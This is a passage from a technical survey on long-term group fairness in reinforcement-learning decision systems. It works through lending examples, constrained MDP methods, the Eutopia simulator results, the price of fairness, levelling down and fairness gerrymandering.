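Because of Simpson's paradox, two groups can have equal acceptance rates in every round but very unequal rates overall. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) give an extreme example in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*. In the first month, a bank refuses all its applicants, one from group A and 100 from group B. In the second, it accepts all its applicants, 100 from A and one from B. The groups' acceptance rates are equal in each month, but over the whole period the bank accepts 99% of A's applicants and 1% of B's.

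Their alternative adds up first and divides afterwards:

$$\left|\frac{S_0(\pi)}{D_0(\pi)} - \frac{S_1(\pi)}{D_1(\pi)}\right| \le \delta.$$

$S_z$ is the group's expected total supply, such as loans to people who would repay, and $D_z$ is its expected total demand, such as applications from people who would repay. With these choices, the formula is a long-run version of equality of opportunity. For the two-round bank, where everyone applies in both rounds, the ratio of loans to applications is half the number of loans per person.

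A difference between two ratios is not a sum of costs over time, so it does not fit the standard CMDP form. In a small problem with known dynamics, the bank can instead choose a minimum rate $c$ and require $cD_z \le S_z \le (c+\delta)D_z$ for both groups. These conditions are linear in the occupancy measure, so the bank can solve a linear program for each of many values of $c$ and keep the best result.

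For neural networks, Xu and colleagues work out how each action affects a group's ratio. If $A^S$ and $A^D$ are the action's advantages for supply and demand, its effect is

$$\frac{1}{D_z}\Big(A^S - \frac{S_z}{D_z}A^D\Big).$$

An action therefore raises the ratio if it adds more supply than the current ratio times the demand it adds. The ELBERT-PO algorithm uses this formula to penalise the squared gap between the groups' ratios. In a lending simulation, the gap was 87.5% lower than with ordinary PPO. However, because the penalty has a fixed weight, the algorithm does not guarantee a gap below a chosen $\delta$.

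Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio ignores the level of demand. A bank that accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 5 of 10 from the other satisfies the criterion, even if its own refusals are why so few people in the second group apply. They show that adding a separate term can control demand.

### Limits at every step and limits on the final state

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, require the gap $\Delta_t$ in some measure of group welfare to stay small throughout:

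$$|\Delta_t| \le \omega \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the measure is the share of each group that is qualified, keeping $\Delta_t$ small at every step can be impossible from the start. At the two-round bank, 80% of group A and 40% of group B are strong before the bank makes any decision. A weaker constraint requires $\Delta_t$ to be small only as $t$ becomes large, but it allows any amount of unfairness in earlier steps.

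A requirement on the final state compares the groups' whole distributions of characteristics at some late time $T$:

$$\Pr(x_T \mid \text{group A}) = \Pr(x_T \mid \text{group B}).$$

*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines long-term fairness by long-run outcomes instead of single decisions. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) looks for a policy under which the population settles into a fair distribution, assuming that the dynamics are fixed and the designer knows them. If no such policy exists, no other method can solve the same problem under the same assumptions, so the designer has to change the definition of a fair state or the form of the objective.

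Requiring the groups to reach equal final states doesn't prevent both from ending up badly off. If both groups respond to loans as in the leg-up illustration, each settles at 75% qualified when the bank lends to everyone and at 25% when it lends to nobody, so both policies satisfy the requirement. The requirement also places no limits on how the bank treats people before time $T$. *Striking a Balance* therefore adds a requirement of short-term fairness towards the people who take part in each period.

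### Advantage regularisation

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, change how PPO scores actions instead of changing the reward. Let $\Delta_t$ be the unfairness measured over all decisions so far, and $\omega$ the amount the designer tolerates. When $\Delta_t$ is above $\omega$, the learner replaces the usual advantage $\hat A$ with

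$$\beta_0 \hat A + \beta_1(\omega - \Delta_t) + \beta_2 \min(0,\ \Delta_t - \Delta_{t+1}).$$

When unfairness is within the tolerance, only the first term remains. The last term penalises an action if unfairness increases at the next step. For example, with $\Delta_t = 0.20$, an action that raises unfairness to 0.23 gets a penalty of $0.03\beta_2$, while one that lowers it to 0.18 gets none.

The middle term penalises the learner for being in an unfair state. Because it does not depend on the action, it lowers the score of every action in that state equally and cancels out on average in an exact policy gradient. It can affect training only indirectly, for example through PPO's limit on the size of updates. The last term therefore has most of the effect on training, but it accounts for only the next step. It penalises a loan that widens the gap this month and narrows it over the next year,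 an objection Xu and colleagues also raise.

Yu and colleagues' method still requires a designer to choose $\omega$ and the three $\beta$ values, although they argue that it avoids the arbitrary weights of a fairness penalty in the reward.

They tested it in three simulations:

- In the first, an agent looked for incidents at several sites but could not watch them all. With ten sites and six units of attention, advantage regularisation earned more reward and was fairer than a penalty in the reward. CPO was about as fair but took two to three times as long to train.
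- In lending, the method earned more than a bank that followed equality of opportunity with full knowledge of repayment rates, but was somewhat less fair. CPO was among the fairest methods but failed to make a profit.
- In a vaccination task, the simple reward penalty was equally fair and did slightly better on reward.

### Learning with unknown dynamics

Advantage regularisation comes with no guarantee on the total unfairness during learning. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab et al., 2023) proves such a guarantee for a learner that does not know how the population will respond. At each step, the learner chooses a policy for the whole population and incurs a loss and some disparity between groups. It aims to minimise the total loss while keeping the total disparity within a limit.

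The algorithm combines optimistic exploration with primal-dual updates of a penalty weight on disparity. With high probability, its regret and total constraint violation over $K$ episodes both grow no faster than $\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that some policy keeps disparity below the limit by a positive margin, and that rewards and dynamics are linear in a known set of features.

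These are the same growth rates that Efroni and colleagues prove for small, finite problems, but here an episode is a run of the whole population rather than one applicant's two rounds. A lender has only one population and cannot return it to its starting condition, so a guarantee over thousands of episodes is mainly useful in simulation.

The guarantee also depends on how well the measure captures disparity. According to Xu and colleagues, Yin and colleagues add up the squared gaps in each round's rates. That total would be zero in the example where the bank accepts 99% of one group and 1% of the other.

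### Splitting a long-run gap by cause

A gap in outcomes may come from the bank's decisions, from their later consequences or from conditions that the bank did not create. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, by Lear and Zhang, separates these sources. It measures each person's total qualification gain, the sum of the changes in their qualifications over time, and compares the groups' averages. A policy satisfies qualification gain parity if the averages are equal.

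The method compares three quantities for each group:

1. the gain under the bank's policy;
2. the gain if people moved between states as they do under the bank's policy, but each step's gain was what it would have been after a refusal;
3. the gain if the bank refused everyone.

The direct effect is quantity 1 minus quantity 2, and the delayed effect is quantity 2 minus quantity 3. Lear and Zhang call quantity 3 the spurious effect, because the bank's policy doesn't contribute to it. The three effects add up to the total gain.

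Suppose a bank lends to everyone for two rounds. At the start, half of group A is strong and everyone in group B is weak. A loan raises a weak person's chance of becoming strong from 0.1 to 0.5. A strong person becomes weak with probability 0.2, with or without a loan. Becoming strong counts as a gain of 1 and becoming weak as a loss of 1.

| Effect | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
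| Direct | 0.340 | 0.600 | −0.260 |
| Delayed | −0.060 | −0.120 | 0.060 |
| Spurious | −0.085 | 0.170 | −0.255 |
| Total gain | 0.195 | 0.650 | −0.455 |

In group B, the bank makes 1.5 loans per head to weak people, and each raises the chance of a gain by 0.4, so the direct effect is 0.6. The delayed effect is negative because the first loans leave an extra 40% of the group strong in round 2. Without a further loan, a strong person can expect to lose 0.2, while a weak person can expect to gain 0.1.

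The example also shows a weakness of qualification gain parity. Group B catches up by gaining much more than group A, but this unequal gain makes the policy fail the criterion. After two rounds, 69.5% of A and 65% of B are strong. Equal gains would have preserved the original gap of 50 percentage points. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version that adds the initial difference, which here leaves a gap of only 4.5 points.

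"Spurious" is a slightly misleading name, since the effect is real. Nor does it mean that the environment treats the groups unequally. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) tests for unequal treatment by comparing the rewards that two groups get in the same state after the same action:

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid z_1,s,a]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid z_0,s,a]\big)\Pr(s,a\mid z_0).$$

In the example this is zero, because the groups respond to loans in the same way. The spurious difference of −0.255 comes entirely from the groups' different starting points.

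### When short-term and long-term fairness agree

Lear and Zhang connect their long-run measure to a short-term criterion called benefit fairness. It requires that people in different groups who would benefit equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. Benefit fairness makes the direct effects equal across groups if the people the bank deals with also have the same distribution of possible benefits in each group.

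Without that condition, the two aims can conflict. The bank that lends to everyone satisfies benefit fairness, but its direct effects differ by 0.26 because more members of group B are weak and have something to gain. Equalizing the direct effects would not remove the delayed and spurious differences.

Lear and Zhang tested their method on simulated lenders, with and without a penalty for departures from benefit fairness. Both versions reduced the gap in qualification gains more than Yu and colleagues' method did, as expected, since they trained on that measure. During training, the direct effect changed more than the delayed effect. The benefit penalty reduced the direct difference further but tended to lower the bank's profit.

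The effects of fairness also depend on the time horizon and the dynamics. Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias*, studied allocations in which bias changes over time. When the decision-maker knew how it changed, fairness reduced utility over a short horizon, but the two aims were aligned over a long one. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites a related result by Somerstep and colleagues, who showed that the effects of decisions on people can remove the conflict between common fairness criteria.

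### The Eutopia simulator

Palit and colleagues built Eutopia to compare fairness in decisions with fairness in outcomes when a bank's policy also changes who applies. Researchers call such dynamics performative. The simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on American census records. Men are wealthier on average.

The average loan is \$30,000, at 18% interest. A borrower who repays becomes wealthier by 17% of the loan, and one who defaults loses nothing. Each person has a fixed default risk between 5% and 25%, which is lower for people who start out wealthier than others in their group. Group $g$ applies at the rate

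$$\lambda_g(t) = f(\mu_g) + 0.3\sum_{t_j < t} e^{-2(t-t_j)},$$

where the $t_j$ are the times of past approvals in the group, and $f$ rises with the group's mean wealth $\mu_g$ relative to the population's. The direct encouragement from an approval fades almost completely within 3.5 time units, while an episode lasts 100. Wealth has a more lasting effect, because a group that receives more loans becomes richer and then applies more.

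The bank maximises profit plus one of six fairness terms. Each term uses either the two groups' mean wealth (an outcome) or the rates at which the bank approves their creditworthy applicants (an opportunity). The bank tries to raise the sum of the two groups' values, raise the lower value or reduce the gap between them. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of the fairness term. Each learner trained for 1,000 episodes and then ran for 3,000 more, with ten random seeds.

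The table gives the results for a learner that models how the population responds to its policy. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, with standard deviations across seeds. A growth ratio above 1 means men's wealth grew faster.

| Fairness term | Final wealth gap | Growth ratio, men to women | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 | 7.50 |
| Opportunity: gap | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 | 7.44 |
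| Opportunity: lower rate | 208 ± 1,329 | 1.23 | 6.71 |
| Opportunity: sum | 535 ± 1,187 | 1.78 | 6.76 |
| Outcome: gap, fixed weight | 46.5 ± 82 | 1.05 | 4.91 |
| Outcome: gap, learned multiplier | 72 ± 298 | 1.06 | 1.30 |
| Outcome: poorer group's wealth | 3,082 ± 27 | 0.10 | 1.27 |
| Outcome: sum | 1,956 ± 1,013 | 0.14 | 4.72 |

Penalising the opportunity gap made little difference compared with maximising profit alone. The bank had to keep the gap between groups in approval rates for creditworthy applicants below 0.10, and it soon did. The multiplier on the penalty fell to its minimum within 40 episodes and stayed there for most of the run, so the bank was free to maximise profit.

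Approval rates count only people who apply. Men started out wealthier, applied more, received more loans and became wealthier still. They eventually filed 5.8 million applications and received 318 loans per head, compared with 1.5 million and 80 for women. The share of women who got a loan in each episode peaked early and fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to 12%. Women gradually applied much less often. Palit and colleagues say that women stopped applying altogether, but the simulator keeps a group's basic application rate from falling below a quarter of its level at equal wealth.

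Men also missed out under the same penalty, with 24% of men and 21% of women never receiving a loan. With a fixed-weight penalty on the wealth gap, only 1% of each group never received one, and the two groups submitted similar numbers of applications. A wealth penalty still has an effect after approval rates are equal, because any new difference in applications soon creates a difference in wealth.

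Under the best policy, however, the absolute gap widened from 13.2 to 46.5. It became small only relative to the growth in mean wealth, which was about 740 for women and 770 for men.

### How well the results support the conclusion

Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term equity requires a fairness term based on outcomes and a learner that models the population's response. The case for an outcome-based term is fairly strong when the term penalises a wealth gap in either direction. But maximising total wealth, or the poorer group's wealth, produced larger gaps than any of the opportunity terms, this time in women's favour. The advantage therefore comes from penalising the gap rather than from using outcomes in general. The comparison also favours this penalty because the wealth gap is one of the main measures of success.

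The headline figures of 46.5 and 4.91 million for the wealth-gap penalty were obtained with a fixed fairness weight of 1.87, while the other fairness terms used a learned multiplier. With a learned multiplier, the wealth-gap penalty yielded only 17% of the maximum profit, compared with about two thirds at the fixed weight. A multiplier that keeps adjusting therefore cannot explain the fixed-weight result, although Palit and colleagues partly attribute the penalty's success to it.

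Some of the averages hide large differences between runs. The reported gap is computed from averages across runs, so a run in which men end far ahead can cancel one in which women do. With the learned multiplier, the reported gap is 72, but the average gap within individual runs is 252. The figure of 208 for the lower approval rate has a standard deviation of 1,329, so it is almost useless as a guide to a typical run. With the fixed weight, the mean and spread suggest a typical gap of roughly 90, still far below the 1,087 under the opportunity penalty.

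The evidence that a learner must model the population's response is weak. The main comparison was with a simple policy-gradient learner that approved almost everyone in five of the six cases. It earned only about 1.1 million even without a fairness term, so it was a poor lender to begin with. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a stronger standard algorithm that does not model the response, beat the headline result on both wealth gap and profit when trained with the wealth-gap penalty, reaching a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million.

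Palit and colleagues set SAC aside because it settled on nearly the same approval cut-off whatever the fairness term. But its wealth gap was 8 under the wealth-gap penalty and about 1,510 under the opportunity terms, even though average approval rates were the same. SAC's results therefore support penalising outcome gaps but undermine the case for modelling the response. The learner that did model the response also trained on a simplified copy of the simulator's equations, an advantage no real lender has.

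The results also depend on the dynamics Palit and colleagues chose. In their model, a default never makes a borrower poorer, so lending more to the disadvantaged group cannot reduce its wealth. The same policy could do harm in the model of Liu and colleagues, where defaults lower credit scores.

Even within Eutopia, the result is sensitive to the settings. Palit and colleagues tested the wealth-gap penalty with a learned multiplier under different settings. When they doubled the strength of the population's response, the average gap in individual runs rose from 252 to 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193. When they doubled the initial wealth gap, the average gap rose to 673 and the bank's profit fell by 55%.

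## What the constraints cost in performance

A fairness constraint usually lowers what the decision-maker can earn. The price of fairness expresses the loss as a share of the best unconstrained return:

$$\text{PoF} = 1 - \frac{J(\pi_{\text{fair}})}{J(\pi^*)}.$$

For the two-round bank, cutting the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 loans per head lowers the average profit from 1.2 to 1.1, a drop of $0.1/1.2 \approx 8.3\%$.

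The Lagrange multiplier gives the cost of tightening the limit slightly. In this example it is 1/6 of profit per unit of gap, so reducing the gap by 0.6 costs $0.6 \times 1/6 = 0.1$ of profit. The multiplication works because the multiplier is constant over the whole range. In general, the multiplier rises as the limit tightens, because the bank uses the cheapest ways of closing the gap first.

If all of group A were strong, the gap would start at 1.2. First-round loans to weak applicants in B could close 0.9 of it at a cost of 1/6 per unit, but the last 0.3 would cost 1/2 per unit. Exact parity would then cost 0.30, or 21% of the unconstrained profit of 1.4. Multiplying the final multiplier by the whole gap would give 0.60, twice the actual cost. A regulator who knows only the current multiplier can therefore calculate an upper bound on the total cost, but that bound may be far too high.

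### When one round makes fairness expensive

Jabbari and Wang study how high the price can go in the lending model of Liu and colleagues, where loans change credit scores. They sort applicants by the average effect of a loan:

| Category | Bank | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | gains | rises |
| Extractive | gains | falls |
| Investment | loses | rises |
| Unprofitable and degrading | loses | falls |

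Like Liu and colleagues, they assume that the bank's cut-off for profit is stricter than the applicant's for benefit, which rules out the extractive category. Their fairness limit applies to the groups' mean scores after the loans:

$$|\mu'_A - \mu'_B| \le \alpha.$$

With a single round of lending, the most profitable fair policy sets a cut-off score for each group and may use a lottery for applicants exactly at the cut-off. In the worst case, its price of fairness approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

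A simplified version of their argument uses scores from 0 to 1. Everyone in group A always repays, while people in group B have slightly lower scores and repay half the time. The bank gains 1 from a repayment and loses 1 from a default, and the borrower's score rises or falls by 0.5. Loans to B earn nothing on average and leave its mean score unchanged. Lending to everyone in A would raise A's mean by 0.5, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the bank can lend to only about 10% of A. The bank therefore loses 90% of its profit without any benefit to group B.

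Jabbari and Wang prove a similar result for groups that are almost identical. Suppose 99% of each group almost never repays, so the bank never lends to them, and the other 1% is as in the example. Lending to all of A's good applicants now raises A's mean by only 0.005, so the price is zero at a limit of 0.05. For the price to reach 90%, the limit $\alpha$ would have to be 0.0005. The price can therefore approach 100% for nearly identical groups only if the limit is much tighter than the small difference between them.

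### Why a longer horizon can lower the price

Over many rounds, the bank can lend to investment candidates until they become profitable. Jabbari and Wang analyse a policy that keeps lending to everyone in the profitable and investment categories who has repaid so far. Most of these borrowers eventually reach the maximum score, $x_{\max}$. The bank's early losses are finite while its later profits continue indefinitely, so the share of profit lost shrinks towards a small number proportional to the default rate.

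The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The bank never lends to unprofitable and degrading applicants.
- The people it does lend to contribute at least $\beta$ more points to A's mean score than to B's.
- Each of them defaults with probability at most $\beta/(N x_{\max})$, where $N$ is a large constant.
- Each repayment cuts the chance of default to a third or less, and people with the maximum score never default.

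The limit on defaults matters most. With $\beta = 20$, $x_{\max} = 100$ and $N = 10$, nobody the bank lends to may default more than 2% of the time. A loan to such a person loses money only if a default costs more than 49 times the profit on a repaid loan. If a default costs four times that profit, as in one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, every investment candidate defaults more than 20% of the time. The assumption therefore excludes all of them, and the policy starts by lending to the same people as a bank that cares only about this month's profit. With the constants in the published proof, $N$ would have to be above 2,400, which allows about one default in 12,000 loans, although a sharper proof could probably allow more.

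The proof also does not account for one group having more people to whom the bank will never lend. Suppose that 90% of A and 60% of B have a score of 70 and almost always repay, and that everyone else has a score of 20 and gets no loans. The groups' means are 65 and 50. Once the borrowers reach 100, the means are 92 and 68, so the gap has grown from 15 to 24. The stated assumptions allow this case with $\beta = 20$, yet the theorem implies that the gap will shrink by more than 10. Jabbari and Wang say they want to exclude a lead that comes only from A having fewer people with very bad scores, but their formal condition does not. Such a lead is not unusual, since past disadvantage could easily leave a group with more people whom no lender will accept.

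A small performance loss also requires a loose fairness limit. In this example $\alpha$ must be at least 28, nearly twice the starting gap, so the groups would satisfy the limit before the bank made any loans.

A second theorem drops the limit on defaults but has the bank lend to each person many times before updating the score. If scores move up or down by 2 points and there are 100 rounds, the bank makes about 92 loans per person per round. The proof has the same gap for people who never get a loan.

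### The simulation

Jabbari and Wang's simulation is better evidence for investment than their theorems, because it allows frequent defaults. It followed one million simulated people for 100 rounds. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with a mean of 90 in group A and 70 in group B, and the chance of repayment rose in a straight line with the score. Jabbari and Wang compared four policies:

- one that maximised each round's profit;
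- the investment policy, which maximised expected growth in scores;
- a cut-off policy with a fairness limit of 0.01;
- a linear program that made the expected gap exactly zero in every round.

The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more in total than any of the others.

However, the printed settings cannot be right. In them, the bank gains 2 from each repayment and loses 2 from each default, while a borrower's score rises by 2 after a repayment and falls by 14 after a default. These values would make most of group B extractive, which the model rules out. Swapping the two default values, so that the bank loses 14 and the score falls by 2, removes the problem and fits the paper's description of a second, riskier setting.

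With the numbers swapped, the bank loses 2.8 on the first loan to an average member of B. If that person's score followed its expected path, the bank would lose money for about 16 rounds and recover its losses by about round 34. Over 100 rounds, the investment pays off well. With a discount factor of 0.9, it never pays off, because the early losses outweigh all later profits.

The simulated population was also unusually easy to help. Hardly anyone in either group started with a score below 50, so almost everyone could improve with loans. Jabbari and Wang used real FICO scores only for the one-round experiments.

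A bank that values long-run profit would choose to invest in this simulation even without a fairness rule. The rule therefore costs little because fairness and long-run profit overlap here, which may not be true in other environments. In a 200-step simulation, *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* found that a long-term fair policy made a cumulative profit but earned less than the unfair policy. Policies that enforced equality of opportunity at every step lost money.

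### The levelling-down objection

The price of fairness measures only the decision-maker's loss, so it misses levelling down, in which a parity constraint makes the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that developers can rarely justify levelling down in practice.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can flag more Black patients as high risk, but this causes more false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the only way left to equalise the rates of missed cases is to miss more cancers among white patients, which does not help Black patients.

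Fairness constraints can make the better-off group's results worse because developers demand equality while keeping overall accuracy as high as possible. Changing the decisions the system is least sure about, in both groups, achieves equality with the least loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group's results got worse. Developers may not notice this, since fairness reports often include only the gap.

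A Lagrange multiplier creates the same incentive in a constrained MDP, because the bank narrows the gap in whichever way costs less. This is why the bank that loses 3 on a bad loan refuses strong applicants in group A, and why Satija and colleagues warn about their own algorithms.

The levelling-down objection concerns losses to the better-off group that benefit nobody in the other group. If a bank has a fixed number of loans to make, refusing someone in A frees a loan for someone in B, so that loss is not levelling down.

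### Ways to avoid levelling down

A designer can set a floor under each group's return, as a group budget does when the harm is a refusal. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose such floors, which they call minimum rate constraints. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping equality but adding each group's outcome without any fairness rule as a baseline. (The text says that no group may be "better off" than this baseline, but only "worse off" would prevent levelling down.)

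For the two-round bank that loses 3 on a bad loan, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Loans per head, A | Loans per head, B | Average profit | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Gap at most 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Gap at most 0.2, neither group worse off | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 42% |
| Maximise the worse-off group's loans | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 133% |

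Protecting group A raises the performance loss from 25% to 42%, because the bank has to close the gap by making bad loans. A floor without a parity rule does not require equality, and a floor that is too high may be impossible for any policy to meet.

Maximising the return of the worst-off group means no one has to choose a floor, but the last row of the table shows that the bank then needs a limit on its losses. Another problem is that a group that is very hard to help can take up all the resources, as *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) points out.

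Helping the worst-off first can still raise average welfare in the long run. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) compares this policy with helping whoever would gain the most right away. In the paper's model, people's welfare rises when they get help and falls when they don't, and better-off people gain more from help and lose less without it.

Suppose help raises a person's welfare by 4 to 6 points, going without lowers it by 0.5 to 1, and the budget covers 25% of people each period. Helping the neediest eventually lifts everyone to where gains are largest and losses smallest, and average welfare then grows by $0.25 \times 6 - 0.75 \times 0.5 = 1.125$ per period. A policy that keeps helping the same people lets the rest decline, and the average grows by only $0.25 \times 6 - 0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$.

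Helping the neediest does better than the other policy only if the budget is large enough. When the budget covers only 5% of the population, helping the neediest leaves everyone poor and lowers average welfare by 0.75 per period, compared with 0.65 under the other policy. Wu and colleagues prove both results under general conditions. In simulations that started from American household survey data, helping the neediest produced lower average welfare at first and then overtook the other policy.

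Welfare functions offer a compromise between the average and the minimum. One family used by Cousins and colleagues is

$$W_p(v) = \Big(\frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g} v_i^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

where $v_i$ is the return of group $i$ and $g$ is the number of groups. At $p = 1$ this is the average, and as $p$ falls, the worse-off groups count for more, until only the minimum matters. At $p = 0$, defined as a limit, it is the geometric mean. That gives 1.13 for the unconstrained policy in the table and 0.89 for the levelled-down one, so the designer would have no reason to level down. The minimum alone is 0.8 for both and cannot tell them apart.

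A welfare function does not guarantee any particular limit on the gap, and someone has to choose $p$. The best policy can also depend on what happened earlier, so two systems in the same state may have to act differently. Suppose each decision gives a benefit of 1 to one of two groups, and the aim is to maximise the smaller return. If the groups start equal, each should get half the decisions. If one group received a benefit of 1 in the previous step and $\gamma = 0.9$, it should get 44% of the decisions from then on.

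Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, combine three aims in the reward: the decision-maker's utility, the groups' qualifications and the gap between those qualifications. With suitable weights, their method provably respects what they call the "no-harm" principle. But the designer has to find those weights, which do not translate directly into a limit a regulator could set.

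All of these methods treat the environment as fixed. Satija and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead pay to change it. Suppose the original two-round bank, which loses 1 on a bad loan, could offer financial advice that made every weak borrower strong by round 2. A first-round loan to a weak applicant would lose 1 and then earn 1, so closing the gap would cost nothing. This would save the bank 0.1 per applicant compared with the best fair policy, so it should pay at most that much for the advice. If a system is still learning, however, its earlier data may no longer apply after the change. Keeping every policy fair during learning would then require even stronger assumptions.

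### Who bears the cost

In the original two-round example, the bank bears the whole cost of 0.1 per applicant and group A keeps all its loans. A real bank might pass some of this cost on to borrowers through higher interest rates. When bad loans lose 3, group A shares the cost, but the 25% price of fairness does not show this.

A system can also disadvantage the people it deals with while it is still learning. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) shows that the most efficient learner can put the whole burden of exploration on one group. In the paper's example, two groups share an option that is bad for both, but the learner has to try it to find that out. Group A's best option is worth 0.5 more than the shared one, and group B's is worth 0.7 more. Trying the shared option on A therefore loses less reward, so the efficient learner eventually tests it almost only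 on A, the group whose best option is already worse.

Baek and Farias instead divide the burden of exploration by a bargaining rule. They measure how much each group gains from sharing information compared with learning alone, and maximise the sum of the logarithms of these gains. In a 3,000-round simulation of the two-group example, the rule spread exploration over both groups and raised total regret by 4.7%.

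They also applied the rule to dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, with the records of 5,700 patients. The table gives each racial group's gain from shared learning.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient learner | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
| Bargaining rule | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

Group C's gain more than tripled, while the total fell by only 0.8%. Most of the loss was in group B, whose gain dropped by 29%. When Baek and Farias grouped patients by age instead, the total fell by about 6%. These are long-run calculations from a model fitted to the records, and they don't show how patients would fare in a trial of ordinary length.

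## When the groups are defined or recorded wrongly

A limit on the gap between groups protects only the groups that the designer chose, and only if the records put people in the right groups. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues assume that the decision-maker observes everyone's group and that nobody changes group during training. They note that earlier papers, including those by Jabbari, Wen, Satija, Yin, Xu and their colleagues, make the same assumptions. A lender whose group records are wrong therefore can't rely on the guarantees in these papers.

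### Gaps inside a group

Suppose group B of the two-round bank consists of two equal halves, B1 and B2. At the start, 80% of applicants in B1 are strong, as in group A, and none in B2 are. Group B as a whole is still 40% strong, so the bank's best policy under a limit of 0.2 doesn't change. The bank lends to every strong applicant, and in round 1 it also lends to weak applicants in B with probability 2/3.

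Each first-round loan to a weak applicant leads to 1.5 loans on average. Members of B1 therefore get $1.6 + 0.2 \times 2/3 \times 1.5 = 1.8$ loans per head, while members of B2 get $2/3 \times 1.5 = 1.0$. The average for B is 1.4, which is within the limit of 0.2 below group A's 1.6. But B2 is 0.6 below group A, three times the limit.

B2 could do even worse while the bank's profit stayed the same. Loans to weak applicants cost the same in both halves, so the bank earns 1.1 per applicant however it divides these loans. If it lends to the weak applicants in B1 first, B2 gets 0.9 loans per head. If it gives all the extra loans to B2, B2 gets 1.2 per head, still 0.4 less than group A.

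In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, race and gender each split a population in half, and a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts 50% of each gender and each race, but no black women or white men.

This can happen unintentionally. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, reports that common fairness methods often satisfy their constraint for each attribute separately but violate it for combinations of attributes. These results all concern one-shot classification.

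A regulator who thinks the original gap between A and B needs correcting would need some reason to ignore the gap between B1 and B2. Both gaps come only from where the groups started, because the bank treats equally strong applicants alike.

In this example, protecting the halves B1 and B2 lowers profit only slightly, and the harder problem is knowing which subgroups to protect. If loans per head in A, B1 and B2 must be within 0.2 of each other, the bank lends to weak first-round applicants in B2 with probability 14/15 and refuses those in A and B1. The three groups then get 1.6, 1.6 and 1.4 loans per head, and the average profit falls from 1.10 to 1.08.

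With $d$ yes-or-no attributes, there are $2^d$ groups that one can define by requiring some of the attributes, which is over a million for 20 attributes. Protecting every conceivable group is impossible, because the people whom a classifier gets wrong are themselves a group. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple class of rules can define from protected attributes. They also weight each gap by the size of the group:

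$$\alpha_g\,\beta_g \le \gamma \quad \text{for every group } g,$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the population and $\beta_g$ is the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. With $\gamma = 0.005$, a group that makes up half the population may differ from the overall rate by one percentage point, but a group that makes up 1% may differ by 50.

This leniency has a statistical reason. If ten attributes each split 100,000 people evenly and independently, each of the 1,024 combinations of all ten contains about 98 people. An acceptance rate measured on 98 people has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so at least one of the rates would probably be off by 15 points or more by chance. But the smallest intersections then get the least protection, and they may be the reason for looking beyond single attributes.

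Checking a classifier against so many groups is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when no available rule fits the data exactly. No efficient method is likely to solve every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often work well in practice.

### A game between a learner and a regulator

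Eaton and colleagues extend this approach to sequential decisions. They maximise total reward subject to a minimum $\alpha_g$ for every group:

$$\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim D}\big[V(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim D}\big[V^g(\pi)\big] \ge \alpha_g \ \text{ for every group } g,$$

where $D$ is a probability distribution over policies and $V^g$ is the reward that the policy collects in states belonging to group $g$. An ordinary primal-dual method would have to update a separate price for each group, which is impractical with a million groups. Eaton and colleagues instead set up a repeated game:

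1. The learner finds the best policy for the current prices, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.
2. The regulator searches for the group that falls furthest below its minimum.
3. The regulator puts a fixed price $C$ on that group and zero on all others. If every group meets its minimum, all prices are zero.

When a group has extra weight $C$, the learner multiplies rewards in that group's states by $1+C$. After many rounds, the algorithm averages the learner's policies and returns the result as a distribution.

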